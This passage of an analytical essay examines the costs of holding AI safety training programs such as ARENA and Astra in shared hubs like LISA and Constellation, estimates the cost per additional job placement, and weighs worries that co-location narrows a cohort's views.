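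New contacts would be a more practical main outcome to measure, because most participants make several. ARENA could ask everyone on the first day to list the people in AI safety they would feel able to ask for help, then repeat the question on the last day and a year later. If the other programs at LISA asked the same questions about contacts and job leads, together they would produce a useful sample much sooner than ARENA could alone.

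## What co-location costs and how it can narrow a cohort's views

### Costs that arise in any building

Most of a training program's spending has little to do with where it is based. The program has to pay teachers and organizers, and it may also give participants stipends and computing power for experiments. Its total budget per participant is therefore a poor measure of what a hub costs.

Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 to ARENA. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) dates it to July 2024, two months before ARENA 4.0 began. Divided among that cohort's 33 participants, the grant comes to about £7,450 each, but the link to ARENA 4.0 comes from a commenter on ARENA's report, and neither grant record confirms it. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) lists the next grant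 as £817,200, and it is even less clear which cohorts that covered. It comes to nearly £14,900 per participant if it paid only for ARENA 5.0 and 6.0, or about £9,700 if it also paid for ARENA 7.0.

Astra's figures are clearer. Constellation offered the current cohort a stipend of $8,400 a month and a compute budget of about $15,000 a month. Over five months, that comes to about $117,000 for a fellow who uses the whole budget, as someone in the empirical stream might. About $75,000 of that is compute, which costs the same wherever the fellow works. The total excludes the fellow's desk and the time of mentors and research managers.

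ARENA would still need teaching assistants in an ordinary office, and Astra fellows would still need an income, so neither the £7,450 nor the $117,000 is a cost of co-location.

Travel, housing and visas are costs of gathering people in one city, whichever office they use. ARENA drew its sixth cohort from countries including Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea, and holding the course in another office near LISA would not have made flights or housing cheaper. But London and Berkeley are expensive places to live, so choosing a shared office there does add to the cost if the organizer would otherwise use a cheaper city. Visas also take time, and ARENA told applicants its final decisions on July 21, 2025, six weeks before the course began. People who can't leave a job or small children for five weeks may not apply at all, and that loss doesn't appear in a program's budget.

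### What a hub charges, and who pays the rest

LISA's *Hot desk*, an undated price list, gives the price of a dedicated space as £648 a month, apparently per person. A hot desk, meaning any desk that is free, costs £450 a month, £120 a week or £30 a day. Weekday lunches and dinners add £85 a week. At these rates, five weeks would cost about £750 per participant for dedicated space and £425 for meals, or roughly £35,000 in total for a cohort of 30. ARENA may pay less, because LISA varies its charges to suit people's circumstances.

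Only part of that £35,000 is the premium for using a hub, since an ordinary office would also charge rent and participants would still need meals. To find the premium, an organizer needs a quote from a nearby office with the same facilities and support.

LISA also depends on grants. Open Philanthropy first gave it $237,000, apparently in November 2023. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* lists another £563,600, which seems to be the July 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy separately granted £640,000 over two years for the coworking space, and its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists £1,268,000 in March 2025. These grants total about $3.4 million. If a funder supports both LISA and a guest program, the program's bill may therefore understate what the funder pays for its place there. LISA's accounts would help to estimate the difference, but its Charity Commission entry gave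 no income or spending in September 2025, eight months after it registered.

Running costs are more fully documented for an office that has since closed. Lightcone, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, ran a hub in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023, and more than 100 people had more or less permanent access. Lightcone spent about $70,000 a month on rent, $35,000 on food and drink and $5,000 on contractors, plus staff time that it guessed at $75,000 a year. That is at most about $1,160 per person a month. Lightcone thought it had paid 1.5 times the rent it needed to, because it stayed in a flexible WeWork space instead of signing a long lease.

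Fees can also make a hub less useful to the people already in it. An anonymous MATS scholar told LISA that its high fees "deter many and prevent greater network effects", though the scholar admired the office and had never felt more productive. LISA offers subsidized rates to some researchers who can't afford a desk, and Fox and colleagues said it hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free. A program can pay participants' fees during the course, but the fees become a problem again when a graduate without a job wants to stay on at £450 a month. Good Ventures lists a £23,575 grant to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative for access fees at a shared office, but doesn't give the number of people or months covered.

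### From a hub premium to a cost per placement

To find what each additional placement costs, divide the premium for the whole cohort by the number of placements that would not have happened in an ordinary office:

cost per additional placement = hub premium ÷ (participants × increase in placement rate)

This example uses invented numbers, apart from LISA's prices and grant. Suppose a cohort of 30 needs an office for five weeks. An ordinary London office would charge £450 per person and LISA about £750, so LISA would cost £300 more per person, or £9,000 more in total. Suppose also that 30% of participants would have AI safety jobs a year after taking the course in the ordinary office.

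A funder that also supports LISA might count its subsidy to LISA as part of the cost. If the March 2025 grant covered two years and 100 people, it came to about £530 per person a month, or roughly £600 for five weeks. Adding this raises the premium to £900 per person and £27,000 in total. The subsidy should be counted only if LISA could manage with a smaller grant without the cohort.

| Placement rate at the hub | Additional placements | Cost of each, counting fees only | Cost of each, counting the subsidy |
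|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.3 | £30,000 | £90,000 |
| 35% | 1.5 | £6,000 | £18,000 |
| 40% | 3 | £3,000 | £9,000 |

The cost triples with the subsidy but varies tenfold with the placement rate, which nobody knows. The table also counts every additional placement as a gain for the field. If half of these participants take jobs that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, the cost of each real addition doubles.

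The premium could also pay for more participants. Suppose a place on the course costs £7,500 and raises a person's chance of a safety job by 20 percentage points. Then £9,000 would buy 1.2 places and produce 0.24 placements. To match that, the hub would have to raise the cohort's placement rate by 0.8 percentage points, or 2.4 if the funder counts the subsidy. Either increase is less than one extra job per cohort, so a small effect on placements could justify the premium.

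### How a cohort's views can narrow

Critics also worry about insularity, a group's tendency to hear, hire and fund mainly people who already share its views. This can start with admissions. ARENA selects people who seem likely to pursue AI safety, and it advertised its sixth course in what it called "relatively narrow channels", such as the 80,000 Hours job board and the field's own Slack groups. LISA chooses other office members partly by cultural fit, with references from MATS mentors, PhD supervisors or employers. Its *Membership overview* also allows it to withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion, even that of a participant in the middle of a program. Someone who loses a desk at LISA also loses professional contacts, so the rule can matter more there than a similar one might at an ordinary rented office.

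The offices and the programs they host also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has supported LISA, ARENA and Constellation, and Astra's mentors include people from Coefficient Giving. A participant who thinks the funder's priorities are mistaken has some reason to keep quiet about it in the office, whether or not anyone has done so.

Months of conversation with the same people can also narrow a cohort's views. Sam Marks of Anthropic told Constellation that talking to safety researchers there was "an essential part" of how he formed his views on threats from AI and on research priorities. Constellation publishes this as praise, which may well be deserved, but a mistaken consensus could spread through a hub in the same way. Employers in the building later hire people they have met there, and some of those recruits help choose the next cohort.

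Much of this narrowing would happen without a shared office. ARENA's advertising and admissions would narrow its cohort just as much if it rented its own floor, and the same funder would probably still fund it. The shared office adds daily contact and makes it easier to hire from a small group of people.

Organizers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, surveyed the attendees. One commenter objected that the attendees were "heavily selected" for agreement with "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views, referring to effective altruism, a movement closely tied to AI safety, and two hubs. The commenter added that attendees had received a reading list of memos by central members of that group, and that the published results presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the group represented about 30%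 of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

An organizer replied that selecting for concern about existential risk was fair at an event on that subject. Attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading them. The answers also varied widely, with estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranging from 5% to 95%. The commenter could still use the names Constellation and Trajan House as shorthand for a set of views and expect readers to understand, though nobody in the exchange had measured opinion inside either place.

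### Complaints about Lightcone and Constellation

Lightcone closed its office partly over worries of this kind. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, had lost confidence that the community it served was doing good, especially after the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange tied to one of the community's main funders. He also thought that Lightcone and Constellation had made the area's "inner circle dynamics" worse, and he regretted giving in to social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people. Many researchers had told him they thought better away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work showed it. A commenter on Lightcone's announcement blamed a high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy and felt a need "to adopt certain views" to operate in the Bay Area.

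Ben Pace, who helped run the office, had a more practical complaint. He saw few new collaborations except between people who already had a long history together. Because he helped run a hub, his view is useful evidence against the main benefit that supporters claim for them, though it is an impression rather than a count. But one person who used the office during a MATS summer reported learning more than three times as fast as before. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of three resident organizations and 13 other people, and heard of benefits he had not known about.

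Lightcone later opened Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly hosts programs and events. Around early 2025, Lightcone described it as more selective and less insular than the old office, with 10 to 20 permanent residents and large events that brought in people from neighboring communities. Lightcone also charged for most things and thought this had made people less "sycophantic". People who pay their own way have less reason to flatter the host, which is a counterargument to the MATS scholar's complaint about LISA's fees.

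Constellation faced similar complaints in 2023, when Redwood Research still ran it. Anonymous critics wrote that ten or more people, five of them Constellation members, had described pressure to conform or defer to others, for example in lunchtime conversations. The critics admitted that these accounts were vague and hard to evaluate. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, written in response, argued that people have a right to face their accusers and that anonymous attacks on a group's culture invite abuse. That is a good reason to treat the numbers cautiously, but people may still have felt the pressure. The criticism and the response are both too old to be a reliable guide to what Astra fellows find there now.

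### Can a hub broaden people's views?

LISA's founders expected the problem. Fox and colleagues planned to support a wide range of research agendas so that the agendas would not all fail together, promised to "guard against groupthink", and looked for humility and curiosity in applicants. These aims are in tension with LISA's membership rules, which call for a "cohesive, research-focused, and mission-aligned identity". Researchers on different agendas may also still agree about how dangerous AI is, how soon the danger will come and which companies to trust.

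A hub can expose people who previously worked alone to more disagreement. Hoagy Cunningham told LISA that when he worked in the British Library, he hardly spoke to anyone and could easily go in circles for weeks. In the MATS cohort's office that preceded LISA, he had plenty of new ideas and people to discuss them with. People whose colleagues have never taken AI risk seriously may also hear informed people argue about it for the first time at a hub.

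Neither the critics nor the hubs have backed their case with before-and-after measurements of opinions. The closest evidence comes from ARENA 6.0, where participants rated their confidence that AI safety was the right field for them at 7.7 out of 10 before the course and 8.4 after it. They became more committed, as the course intends, but did not necessarily agree with one another more.

ARENA could test whether the office narrows participants' views by asking them, in its opening and closing surveys, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which kinds of research deserve more money. If it does, the spread of answers should shrink between the two surveys. Some shrinking would be healthy, because people who learn the same facts ought to disagree less. Satellite programs could ask the same questions for a rough comparison.

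### Visits, free places, speakers and satellites

A program can rent an ordinary office and visit a hub once a week. At LISA's daily rate, five visits by 30 people would cost £4,500. Adding the ordinary office, at the invented quote of £450 per person, would bring the total to £18,000, compared with about £22,500 for five weeks of dedicated space at LISA. The cohort could choose a day with a lunchtime talk, but it would have far fewer chances to meet the same resident twice, and LISA would have to agree to 30 visitors at once. Constellation's Visiting Fellowship brings in researchers from elsewhere for longer, but it is no use to a beginners' course.

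Free places help people who can't afford the fees, but they do less to reduce insularity if the hub awards them by the same test of fit. Lightcone's experience also suggests that free desks may encourage deference. A program could avoid some of these problems by paying for the places itself and choosing recipients by published criteria.

Outside speakers cost less than either, but they don't necessarily bring outside views. Many of ARENA's guests work at organizations that its participants hope to join. A better test, proposed by one commenter in the argument about the 2026 summit, is whether the organizers have invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each rival school of thought. For a training program, those critics might include an academic machine learning researcher who doubts the field's assumptions and a campaigner who wants to halt AI development. They need time for a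 proper argument, ideally with dinner afterward.

Satellite programs take the course to people who can't or won't come to a hub. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* describes one that meets from 9 to 5 on 14 Saturdays between November 21, 2026 and March 6, 2027, with up to 12 people at each session. Participants choose the sections of ARENA's materials that suit their goals, and an instructor helps when they get stuck. Applicants share a sample of code they have written but don't take a coding test. The course is free and includes lunch. Participants pay a $300 deposit, which the organizers refund when they complete their plan and waive for anyone who finds it a barrier.

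People with weekday jobs can therefore study together without moving. They don't meet LISA's residents at lunch, so the organizers would have to arrange introductions to employers themselves. A local group may also include people who would never have applied to a program in London, but it still uses ARENA's materials, so it won't necessarily expose its members to a wider range of ideas about AI safety.

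After its sixth cohort, ARENA decided that further small improvements to the course at LISA were a poor use of its limited resources. It planned to maintain the course's quality but put more effort into satellites and people studying alone, with new content for a broader audience and a better online learning platform. It also asked anyone interested in running the curriculum in the Bay Area to get in touch.
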